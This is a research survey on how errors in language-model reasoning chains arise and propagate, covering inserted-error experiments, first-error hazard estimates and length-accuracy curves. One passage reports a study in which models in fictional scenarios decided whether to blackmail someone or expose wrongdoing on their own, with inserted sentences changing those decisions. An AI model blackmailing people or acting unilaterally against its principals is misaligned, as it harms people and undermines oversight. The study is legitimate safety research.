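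Interventions earlier in the chain did more harm, but most models still recovered nearly every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, kept more than 99% accuracy even when von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps at different points in the same chain.

Adding "Wait" after the intervention raised EXAONE-Deep-32B's recovery rate on the logic problems by 10.9 percentage points at the 10% mark and by 2.2 at the 90% mark, which also suggests that early disruption is harder to overcome. Most of the average gain across models came from chains interrupted by unrelated reasoning. For false facts and wrong steps, the average gain never exceeded about one point, since the models already recovered from nearly all of them.

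Some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been easy to handle because they weren't wrong. Another language model wrote them, and the example in von Recum and colleagues' paper restates the problem correctly. The result for false facts is therefore better evidence of recovery than the result for wrong steps.

Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it introduced no error. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, but only 8% did after a paraphrase. A drop in accuracy after an edit may therefore come from a change in style rather than from a false statement.

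Recovery made the chains longer, and the extra length depended heavily on what had been inserted.

| Inserted text | Extra length in most models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 9% to 20% | 32% in the 1.5B model, 390% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
| False fact | 11% to 21% | 66% in the 1.5B model, 392% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 53% to 167% | 665% in the 1.5B model, 625% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus |

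Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote chains about five times as long after a correct step from another model, so its extra length isn't specific to correcting errors. For most of the other models, a false fact added 1,100 to 2,100 tokens to a 10,000-token chain.

On average, false facts added 45% to the chain's length when inserted at the 10% mark and 75% when inserted at the 90% mark. Late errors may add more because the model has more finished work to recheck. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus accounts for about two-thirds of the average increase, so the trend could come mostly from that one model.

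### Larger and newer models

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model the beginning of a GSM8K solution, either intact or corrupted in one of five ways, and asked it to finish. They used a separate set of 100 problems for each kind of corruption. They didn't compare errors at different positions, but their results show how much the harm from an inserted error varies between models.

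| Corruption | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 18.0 | 58 |
| Changed units | 8.6 | 33 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 |

Few of the models lost close to the 18-point average for wrong calculations. Five of them (Ministral 3B and 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) lost between 25 and 58 points, while the other eight lost about 4 points on average. Among those eight, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point (one problem in 100) higher with the error than without it.

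The figure for changed units probably overstates the harm. In those cases the calculation stayed correct but switched units, for example from minutes to seconds. Many questions didn't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could fail to match the expected number.

A false statement could also lead to a wrong answer without the model adopting it. In one problem, someone does 30 squats and adds five each day. After reading that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45 without using the false sum. Searching later steps only for the number 4 would miss this effect.

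### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

The main objection to all these experiments is that the models didn't make the errors themselves. A program that changes 56 to 54 produces a mistake that a strong model would almost never make and can easily notice, whereas a model's own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its later checks.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much the origin of an inserted sentence matters. They inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the reasoning of models deciding whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing in fictional scenarios. Sentences that they wrote themselves or took from other chains changed the decision little on average. When they instead had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning,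 the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

If errors behave the same way, experiments with artificial errors underestimate the harm natural ones do. That is a big assumption, because the added sentences weren't false and the scenarios had no correct answer to return to. But Tsui found a similar gap with actual errors: models corrected them less often in their own turn than in a user's message. This blind spot was 41.4% even for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap matters for *Fragile Thoughts*, where models called the corrupted text "the partial solution" and treated its error as someone else's typo.

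Liao and colleagues used more natural errors in a benchmark called LaBoR. It contains 53 competition problems, each with a wrong first step that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written in an ordinary attempt. Seven open reasoning models were 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points less accurate, or about two to six problems, when they started from these steps instead of from the question alone. The accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest and most accurate model, did not fall.

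Those drops are much smaller than the 34 and 66 points in the experiment with corrupted write-ups. But the problems were also much harder, and the best model solved only 47% of them, so there was less accuracy to lose. Liao and colleagues kept only wrong first steps from which two DeepSeek models failed to recover, so a typical wrong first step may do even less harm to a strong model.

Artificial errors are still realistic when the wrong information comes from outside, such as when an agent receives a faulty tool result, a false statement in a document or a mistaken report from another agent. Jia and Mu present their experiment as representing such cases. How the error enters the context then matters, because a model may rely on a tool result more than on a line in its own chain.

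### Which results apply to current reasoning models

The claim that late errors are especially harmful has little support for current reasoning models. The strongest evidence for it comes from small models without reasoning training and from errors in the answer itself, and Garcia found that a stated answer influences larger models less. The claim that early errors do more harm has better support because von Recum and colleagues compared interventions at different positions in nine reasoning models. However, the difference was small on problems the models could already solve, and it also appeared after interventions that contained no error.

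The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that strong models recover from one obvious error on an easy problem. *Fragile Thoughts* reports this for models from several developers, and von Recum and colleagues found it in most of the models they tested. Recovery may plausibly depend on difficulty in newer models too, but different tasks will count as difficult. Jia and Mu's evidence comes mainly from two chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a small reasoning model, in which errors propagated in only 3% to 17% of cases, but they corrupted the solution it wrote after its thinking had ended, when it had already worked out an answer.

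None of these studies compares early and late errors in a leading model on problems near the limit of its ability, partly because researchers lack the necessary access. To make an error look like the model's own, a researcher has to write it into the model's thinking. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) does this by starting the thinking with an unhelpful passage and letting the model continue. Liao and colleagues could edit the thinking only in models they ran themselves, because the developers of closed models generally don't let outsiders do so. For closed models, they put the wrong first step in the user's message instead, and the results differed from the main pattern.

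## Where the first mistake falls in models' own reasoning

Experiments with inserted errors measure how much harm a mistake does at a chosen position, but not where models make mistakes on their own. To find that out, researchers split ordinary reasoning traces into steps and look for the earliest wrong one. In most published counts, that step comes near the start, as it would even if every step were equally likely to be wrong.

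### How a trace gets its labels

Annotators must first decide where one step ends and the next begins. A blank line is the simplest boundary, but some solutions have one after every sentence and others run several pieces of reasoning together. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, therefore had a language model redraw the boundaries so that each step was one complete piece of reasoning. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, used smaller steps, splitting a sentence in two if one half stated a result and the other planned to check it. Because the step number depends on these boundaries, the same mistake could be step 4 under one scheme and step 15 under another.

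Finding the first error in a solution is hard, even for experts. For *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, even though the experts could consult reference solutions. The experts labelled only the first error because it is debatable whether a later step that applies valid algebra to a wrong number is correct.

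In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often annotators agreed about errors in physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% to within one step.

Random disagreement between labellers spreads out the distribution of error positions without shifting it, but some labelling mistakes shift it in one direction. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that an error may become visible only several steps after its source, which would place the label too late. Automatic judges can also flag errors that aren't there. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a checker wrongly rejected one early statement about sums of consecutive integers and then flagged 18 steps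 in a row. Flags inherited from an earlier step in this way made up 44% of its false alarms.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Yeadon and colleagues treat the earliest false claim as the first error, whether or not it affects the answer, but don't count a sensible approach that the model tries and drops. Other researchers count only errors that prevent a correct answer. In a long trace, the first error under one definition may come hundreds of steps before the first error under the other.

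### Step number or share of the chain

*ARCHER* (2026) gives the position of a first error as t/T, the step number divided by the chain's total length. Both this ratio and the plain step number can mislead.

Comparing first errors by step number is misleading when chains differ in length. Only about 10 of the 400 GSM8K solutions in *ProcessBench* have a tenth step, so very few first errors can occur there.

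Giving an error's position as a fraction of the chain's length, T, is misleading because T includes everything the model writes after the error. An error at step 20 is halfway through a 40-step chain but a fifth of the way through a 100-step chain.

Whether an event comes earlier in correct or wrong traces can depend on whether its position is measured in words or as a share of trace length. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that, in one group of competition problems, the model typically first revised its work after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. If the correct traces ran to 6,000 words and the wrong ones to 12,000, the first revision would come later in wrong traces by word count but earlier by share of length (25% against 33%).

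### Early errors in failed traces

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the AIME. They split the traces into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, and people checked its labels. A failure onset is an invalid segment that comes directly after a valid one.

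More than 85% of first mistakes fell in the first 30% of the trace. Failed traces also had many more segments than successful ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra length to the model continuing after the mistake with steps that are coherent in themselves but rest on it.

If that is right, the extra length helps explain why first errors appear early. Suppose every step has a 2% chance of containing the first error, and a chain without an error ends after 50 steps. The table shows what happens if chains with an error run longer.

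| Total length of chains with an error | First errors in the first 30% of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | 41% |
| 100 steps | 71% |
| 150 steps | 94% |

The hazard is the same in every row. If failed chains were about two and a half times as long as successful ones, the figure would be 85% even without any special weakness at the start.

A length limit may also have influenced the result. In the paper's main tests, the model could write up to 10,000 tokens and averaged 8,900 on the 2024 AIME, so many failed attempts probably ran until they hit the limit. If the annotated traces had the same limit, the relative position of an error in them depends partly on that limit.

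Of the failed traces, 43.5% contained exactly one invalid segment. The judge marked a segment as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented a correct answer, so a segment that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong result could count as valid. In the bakery chain that begins with 36 rolls, for example, only the first step would be invalid.

Zhu and colleagues also returned to the last valid segment before each onset and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Since these continuations began before the error, they show the model could have avoided it, not that it could recover from it. In the remaining traces, nearly 80%, every continuation failed. The marked segment may not have been decisive in those cases, because the problem may have been too hard for the model or the real mistake may have come earlier.

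The onsets coincided with a brief rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. This suggests that the labels often mark real turning points. Zhu and colleagues used this signal in GUARD, which tries three short continuations when entropy is unusually high and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. GUARD raised the small model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 36.2% to 45.0%.

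GUARD also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" in the last fifth of its token budget. Removing this rule lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 6.8 points, more than removing any one of the three continuations did. So although most onsets came early, part of the gain came from ending the reasoning late in the budget, possibly because more chains reached an answer before the limit.

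### Longer problems bring earlier errors

A task that a program can check avoids the problems of human and model judges. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) asked models to plan a route through a maze described in sentences, collecting keys for locked doors along the way. A program recorded the first action that broke a rule, such as moving between unconnected rooms. In the main test, every maze was 40 by 40 with two keys, but the length L of the correct route varied.

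The share of perfect routes fell roughly as exp(−L/L₀), where L is the number of actions and L₀ ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A constant chance of error per action would produce this curve, and for Gemini-2.5-Flash that chance would be about 1.2%.

The positions of the errors contradict that simple model. With a hazard of 1.2%, about 5.7% of runs should go wrong in the first five actions, whatever the route's length. Those runs should make up 27% of all failures on 20-action routes but only 9% on 80-action routes, which leave many more chances to fail later. Ramezanali and colleagues instead found that Gemini-2.5-Flash's first errors moved towards the start as routes got longer, and that an error at step 5 was substantially more likely on an 80-action route than on a 20-action one.

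So no single hazard applies at every position of every problem. If the hazard were constant within each problem but higher in longer ones, success should fall faster than exponentially with length, but the measured curve was close to exponential. One explanation is that the hazard on long routes is higher at the start but lower towards the end. Another is that mazes of the same length differ in difficulty, which would flatten a curve that otherwise falls faster. Calculating the hazard at each step separately for each route length would help decide between these explanations.

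Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the anticipated complexity of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the start. This fits with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failing earlier on taller Towers of Hanoi. But adding irrelevant facts to the maze description also made first errors come earlier, without lengthening the required route, so any added difficulty may have this effect.

Gemini-2.5-Flash could also think before it wrote its route, so an early wrong action in the route may come from a mistake made late in its thinking. The result therefore doesn't show which parts of a chain of thought are least reliable.

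### Turning counts into a hazard

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models. A large proportion of first errors fall in steps 1 to 4 (counting from 1) on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On two olympiad-level sets, many fall in steps 2 to 6. But faulty solutions averaged only 5.3 steps on GSM8K, 6.8 on MATH and about nine on the olympiad-level sets, so steps 1 to 4 make up most of a typical faulty solution on GSM8K and MATH.

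To correct for this, divide the number of first errors at step k, dₖ, by the number of chains that are still correct and still running when they reach it, nₖ:

hₖ = dₖ / nₖ

If cₖ chains finish at step k without an error, the number that reach the next step is

nₖ₊₁ = nₖ − dₖ − cₖ

Here is an invented example with 1,000 chains.

| Step | Still correct and running | First errors | Finish without an error | Hazard |
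|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 950 | 48 | 50 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 852 | 45 | 207 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 600 | 36 | 264 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 300 | 21 | 179 | 7.0% |
| 6 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 8.0% |

The hazard rises throughout, even though steps 1 to 3 contain 69% of the first errors. When calculating it, leaving out the finished chains matters as much as leaving out the failed ones. Before step 6, 800 of the 1,000 chains have made no error, but only 100 of those are still running. The 8 first errors at step 6 therefore give a hazard of 8%, whereas dividing by all 800 would give 1%.

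A mix of easy and hard problems can still distort the corrected figures, because this kind of hazard is an average over the chains with no mistake so far, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes for agents. Grouping chains by their final length doesn't solve the problem, because an error can change a chain's length.

The number of chains still correct and running can only shrink, so if the uncorrected count of first errors rises from one step to the next, the hazard must be rising too. If the count falls, the hazard may be rising, falling or flat.

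### Which published distributions make the correction

Zhu and colleagues report where errors begin as a share of a trace's length. *seqBench* and *ProcessBench* show the distribution of first errors, but they don't divide the number at each step by the number of chains that reached it without an error. Other researchers could calculate these hazards from *ProcessBench* because it also labels error-free solutions. But the *ProcessBench* team chose similar numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the hazards wouldn't be the models' natural rates. Reweighting could correct for that choice, but not for the solutions the team discarded because the experts disagreed.

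Guo, Wu and Yiu define a step-to-first-error measure for their puzzles, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure their rising error rate directly on chains whose earlier steps were all correct.

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) plot a survival curve and a hazard alongside their counts of first errors. They used 150 mathematics problems and 14 models, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. First errors peaked at steps 3 to 5. Because the number of chains at risk can only shrink, the hazard must have been higher at the peak than at step 1, probably because opening steps often just restate the problem.

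They instead take the peak as evidence that early mistakes are the main cause of failure, and their scoring rule penalises early errors most. The penalty falls as the cumulative hazard (the sum of the hazards so far) rises, and that sum can never decrease, so the rule would penalise early errors most whatever the shape of the hazard. The labels are also uncertain, as scores based on the judge's labels correlate with human scores at 0.64. The judge scored the formal solution that each model wrote after its thinking, so the hazard doesn't describe the thinking itself.

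### Long traces contain many harmless errors

Lee and colleagues annotated 1,260 traces with almost 248,000 steps, including traces by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B. QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps on AIME problems. Lee and colleagues used a model to check whether each reasoning step followed from the earlier steps it depended on. In the reasoning models' traces, most erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer, and most did not lead to a wrong answer. The models often caught mistakes soon after making them. They checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and a finished answer six times.

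In chains this long, a first false step is almost inevitable and is a weak predictor of whether the chain will fail. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, 99% of 456-step chains would contain at least one error, and about three-quarters of the first errors would fall in the first 30% of the chain. This early concentration results from chain length alone and doesn't require errors to make chains longer.

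*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) uses human annotators to label every error in long traces by reasoning models. Unlike first-error labels, these labels can be used to estimate how often errors occur late in a chain that has already gone wrong and perhaps recovered.

### Combining annotation with inserted errors

Annotation can show how often models make mistakes at each position and what kinds they make. In the mathematics traces with every error labelled, 15.4% of errors were calculation errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings and 25.3% were faulty reasoning. Experiments that insert errors often just change a number or an operation, so they cover only some of these kinds of error.

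Annotation can't show how much harm an error did. Inserted errors can, but the experimenter decides how often they occur. The share of chains that fail because of a first error at a given step depends on both kinds of evidence:

share still correct and running × hazard × harm

Suppose 90% of chains reach an early step without an error and 50% reach a late step without one, and the hazard, the chance that such a chain makes its first error at that step, is 2% at both. If natural errors propagated as often as the ones Jia and Mu inserted (33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through), the early step would cause about six failures per 1,000 chains and the late step about two. Most of that gap comes from how many chains reach each step without an error, rather than from how often errors propagate.

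Zhu and colleagues sampled continuations from just before each of the model's own errors, but not from just after. Sampling the same number from both points would show how much each error lowered the model's chance of success.

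## Accuracy as a function of reasoning length

Much of the debate about long reasoning rests on length-accuracy curves, which plot the share of correct answers against reasoning length. Researchers rely on these curves because counting a chain's tokens and checking its final answer is easier than finding its first error, which takes expert labour. The curves often fall at the long end. Researchers draw them in four ways, and in each case something other than unreliable late steps could explain the fall.

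| Curve | What the researcher compares | Another reason why long chains may do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Across problems | Short and long chains, whatever the problem | Harder problems produce longer chains |
| Across samples | Short and long attempts at the same problem | An attempt that is going badly takes longer to finish |
| Across budgets | One model with a smaller or larger token allowance | An instruction to think hard can itself mislead the model |
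| Across trained models | Versions of a model trained to write less or more | The training differs as well as the length |

### Harder problems produce longer chains

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 answers per question from each of four open reasoning models. They divided 90 competition mathematics problems into three equal groups by how often the model solved them. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B used about 5,700 tokens per answer on the easy problems and 16,600 on the hard ones. Even its correct answers to hard problems (12,400 tokens) were longer than its wrong answers to easy ones (11,100). A curve of accuracy against length that pools all the problems would therefore fall even if length made no difference on any single problem, because the longer answers come disproportionately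 from harder problems. The same mix of difficulty distorts the hazard.

The pooled curve falls further for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in its longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in its longest group was 84.4%, a few points below its peak. Both models answered the same problems, so a steep fall isn't inevitable.

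### How equally reliable steps can produce an optimal length

Even on a single problem, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of steps increases. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*When More is Less*, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models to solve sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 in steps of different sizes. This sum contains six additions, so a model can do it in six steps of one addition or two steps of three. Smaller steps are easier to get right, but the model has to get more of them right to solve the problem.

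Suppose a problem has T additions and the model solves it in N equal steps. Wu and colleagues assume that at each step the model picks the wrong part of the sum with probability T/C and miscalculates with probability T/(N × M). C stands for the largest problems the model's training covers, and M for how many additions the model can handle in one step. Accuracy is then

A(N) = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]ᴺ

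where α is a constant. The number of steps that maximises it is

N* = (T/M) × Z/(Z + 1), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

Here e is 2.718…, and W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the w such that w × eʷ equals a given number.

For example, let T = 24, M = 48, C = 2,400 and α = 1. The chance of picking the wrong part is then 1% per step, Z is about −1.149 and N* is about 3.9, so the model does best with four steps of six additions each.

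| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 55% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 47% |

Doubling the difficulty to T = 48 raises the optimum to about 5.7 steps, while doubling the capability to M = 96 lowers it to about 1.9. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives an optimal length that falls as models become more capable.

The formula has no term for a step's position, so every step in a chain of a given length is equally reliable. The curve still bends downwards, so a peak in real data is not evidence that reliability declines along the chain.

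The experimental results are less consistent than the theory with every step being equally reliable. These are the accuracies Wu and colleagues measured on problems with 24 additions, and the error rate per step that each accuracy would imply if errors were independent and permanent.

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
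| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% |

The easiest steps have the highest error rate. As with Hou and colleagues' results, this could mean either that late steps are less reliable or that every step is less reliable in a longer chain. The latter might happen because the model loses its place more easily when each step removes only one number.

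Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary chat models. On the hardest MATH problems, the best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The direction is plausible, but the exact optima are uncertain because the 60 solutions per question varied widely in length. Few solutions shared any one length, so which length scored best depended partly on chance.

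### Short and long attempts at the same problem

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in problem difficulty. For each question, Hassid and colleagues selected the shortest, the longest and a random answer out of 20, excluding any that hit the 32,768-token limit before the thinking ended. The table shows average accuracy on the three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
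|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In every model, picking the longest answer instead of a random one lowered accuracy more than picking the shortest raised it. On some benchmarks, the shortest answer did slightly worse than a random one. The pattern is therefore mainly that unusually long attempts tend to fail. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that length matters mostly on questions a model solves some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and was lower for much shorter or much longer chains.

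Length need not cause the failures. *Re²* (2026) attributes the extra length of wrong chains to models extending or patching a flawed beginning, and a simple example shows how this can make accuracy fall with length. Suppose a model works in blocks of 1,000 tokens. Half its attempts start with a good plan, and in each block these have a 40% chance of ending with the right answer and a 5% chance of ending with a wrong one. The other half start with a poor plan, and both chances are 10%. Attempts that end after one block are right 77% of the time, those that end after five blocks 63%, and those that end after ten 53%. Accuracy falls because most of the long attempts started with poor plans, even though no attempt becomes less reliable as it goes on.

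In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) looked for a feature of reasoning chains that predicts correctness better than length does. They collected 16 chains per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, and compared each chain only with others on the same question. Shorter chains were more often right in most of the models. The share of steps in branches that the model abandoned was a stronger predictor, and it was significant in all ten models.

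The position of the first abandoned step in the chain had little or no relation to whether the answer was correct. This is some evidence against the idea that early errors are especially damaging, although a model can also abandon a branch without errors or keep one that has them.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether abandoned branches do harm. They took 240 chains that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off just before or just after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times from each point.

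| Where the new continuation began | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first abandoned branch | 29.4% right | 36.4% right |
| After the first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Before the last abandoned branch | 23.8% | 27.3% |
| After the last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 16.5% |

All these chains had failed, so the chance of success had to reach zero by the end of each one, and the location of the decline is more informative than the overall decline. The chance of success dropped by 8 to 14 percentage points across an abandoned branch and hardly changed between the first branch and the last. In chains with only one abandoned branch, the middle two rows are out of order, which may hide some decline. When Feng and colleagues replaced the branch with a short summary, DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well as with the branch removed. GPT-oss-120B gained much less from a summary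 of its first branch. Abandoned reasoning apparently still affects models, though the effect is probably smaller in chains that weren't selected for failing.

If abandoned branches are the problem, a long chain without them should be no less accurate than a short one. Wang and Reid (2026) came close to testing this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They sampled many answers per question from 25 models and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that a judge model classified as following the same plan. On MATH-500, the longer answer was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average in 13 reasoning models, but 1.9 points more accurate in five models of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family.

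The small drop in accuracy that Wang and Reid found is hard to reconcile with a fixed chance of a fatal error at each token. Under that assumption, if a short chain is right 90% of the time, one 1.5 times as long should be right at most 0.9¹·⁵ = 85% of the time. That 5-point drop is ten times the one they found. Their result fits the view that only a few tokens are decisive, since two chains with the same plan contain roughly the same decisions however many words they use.

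The use of the extra tokens also mattered. In pairs where only one answer was right, extra checking was more common when the longer answer was the right one, at least in the DeepSeek family and some other reasoning models. Extra elaboration made no difference. But matching the plans may also have excluded the most harmful kind of length. A chain that tries a wrong approach and then backtracks no longer has the same plan as one that goes straight to the answer, so the judge would tend to reject the pair. Wang and Reid's result therefore shows that wordiness is nearly harmless, but it doesn't show the same for long searches.

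### Scatter and systematic error

A model that is wrong on repeated attempts can give the same wrong answer each time (systematic error) or different wrong answers (scatter). Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that longer reasoning reduces systematic error and increases scatter. They trained three small models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning, using length penalties of various strengths to get versions that wrote chains of different average lengths.

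Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised version got 19.5% with more than 12,000. But the share of problems on which the most common answer was right generally kept rising with length. This invented example, with ten attempts at each of two problems, shows how both can happen.

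| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Attempts that are right | 60% | 50% |
| Problems where the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Attempts that differ from the most common answer | 25% | 50% |

The long chains avoid the shared mistake on problem B, but they make more kinds of errors. They would be more accurate than the short chains under a majority vote but less accurate on a single attempt.

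We would expect isolated slips to produce scatter, because a long chain has more places to make one and different slips lead to different answers, but the scatter doesn't show that the slips come late. Some of it may also come from unfinished answers. Training capped length at 16,000 tokens, and if testing did too, a model that averaged more than 12,000 tokens would often have run out of space. Not every model showed the peak, since the unpenalised Qwen3-1.7B did as well as its best penalised versions or slightly better. Hassid and colleagues found only a small effect when they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on short or long chains. It scored 57.9% after training on the short ones and 56.0% after training on the long ones, but the chains it then wrote differed in length by only about 8%.

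Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured scatter in larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance incoherence. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are completely inconsistent.

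Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with reasoning length across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Part of this rise comes from question difficulty, so they also split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate. If the total error was also the same, the longer half must have had less bias, which agrees with what Nohara and colleagues found. The similar accuracy is consistent with the large gaps in Hassid and colleagues' table, because a median split averages the few extremely long attempts, which fail most often, with many less extreme ones.

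When Hägele and colleagues instead gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy on the science questions rose and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. The attempts that run long on their own are probably those in which the model is unsure or has changed direction.

### When the researcher sets the length

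Varying the reasoning budget experimentally avoids the problem that attempts run longer when they are going badly. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, did this to look for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. One task states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. In their reasoning traces, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

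Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this. In both tasks the model was making more use of the input, so input drift doesn't explain the decline in accuracy.

Gema and colleagues also compared imposed reasoning budgets with natural variation in length, and accuracy often followed a different pattern in each. When the fruit question included five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but larger imposed budgets did not cause a similar drop. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell more consistently with natural length than with imposed length. So even on tasks chosen to show harm from long reasoning, part of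 the drop in accuracy comes from which attempts run long.

Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy also seems to depend on distractors. Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted five answers per question by length and found that longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark tested when the prompt contained misleading material. Without that material, longer answers were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks.

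Larger token budgets usually help on difficult tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
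| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

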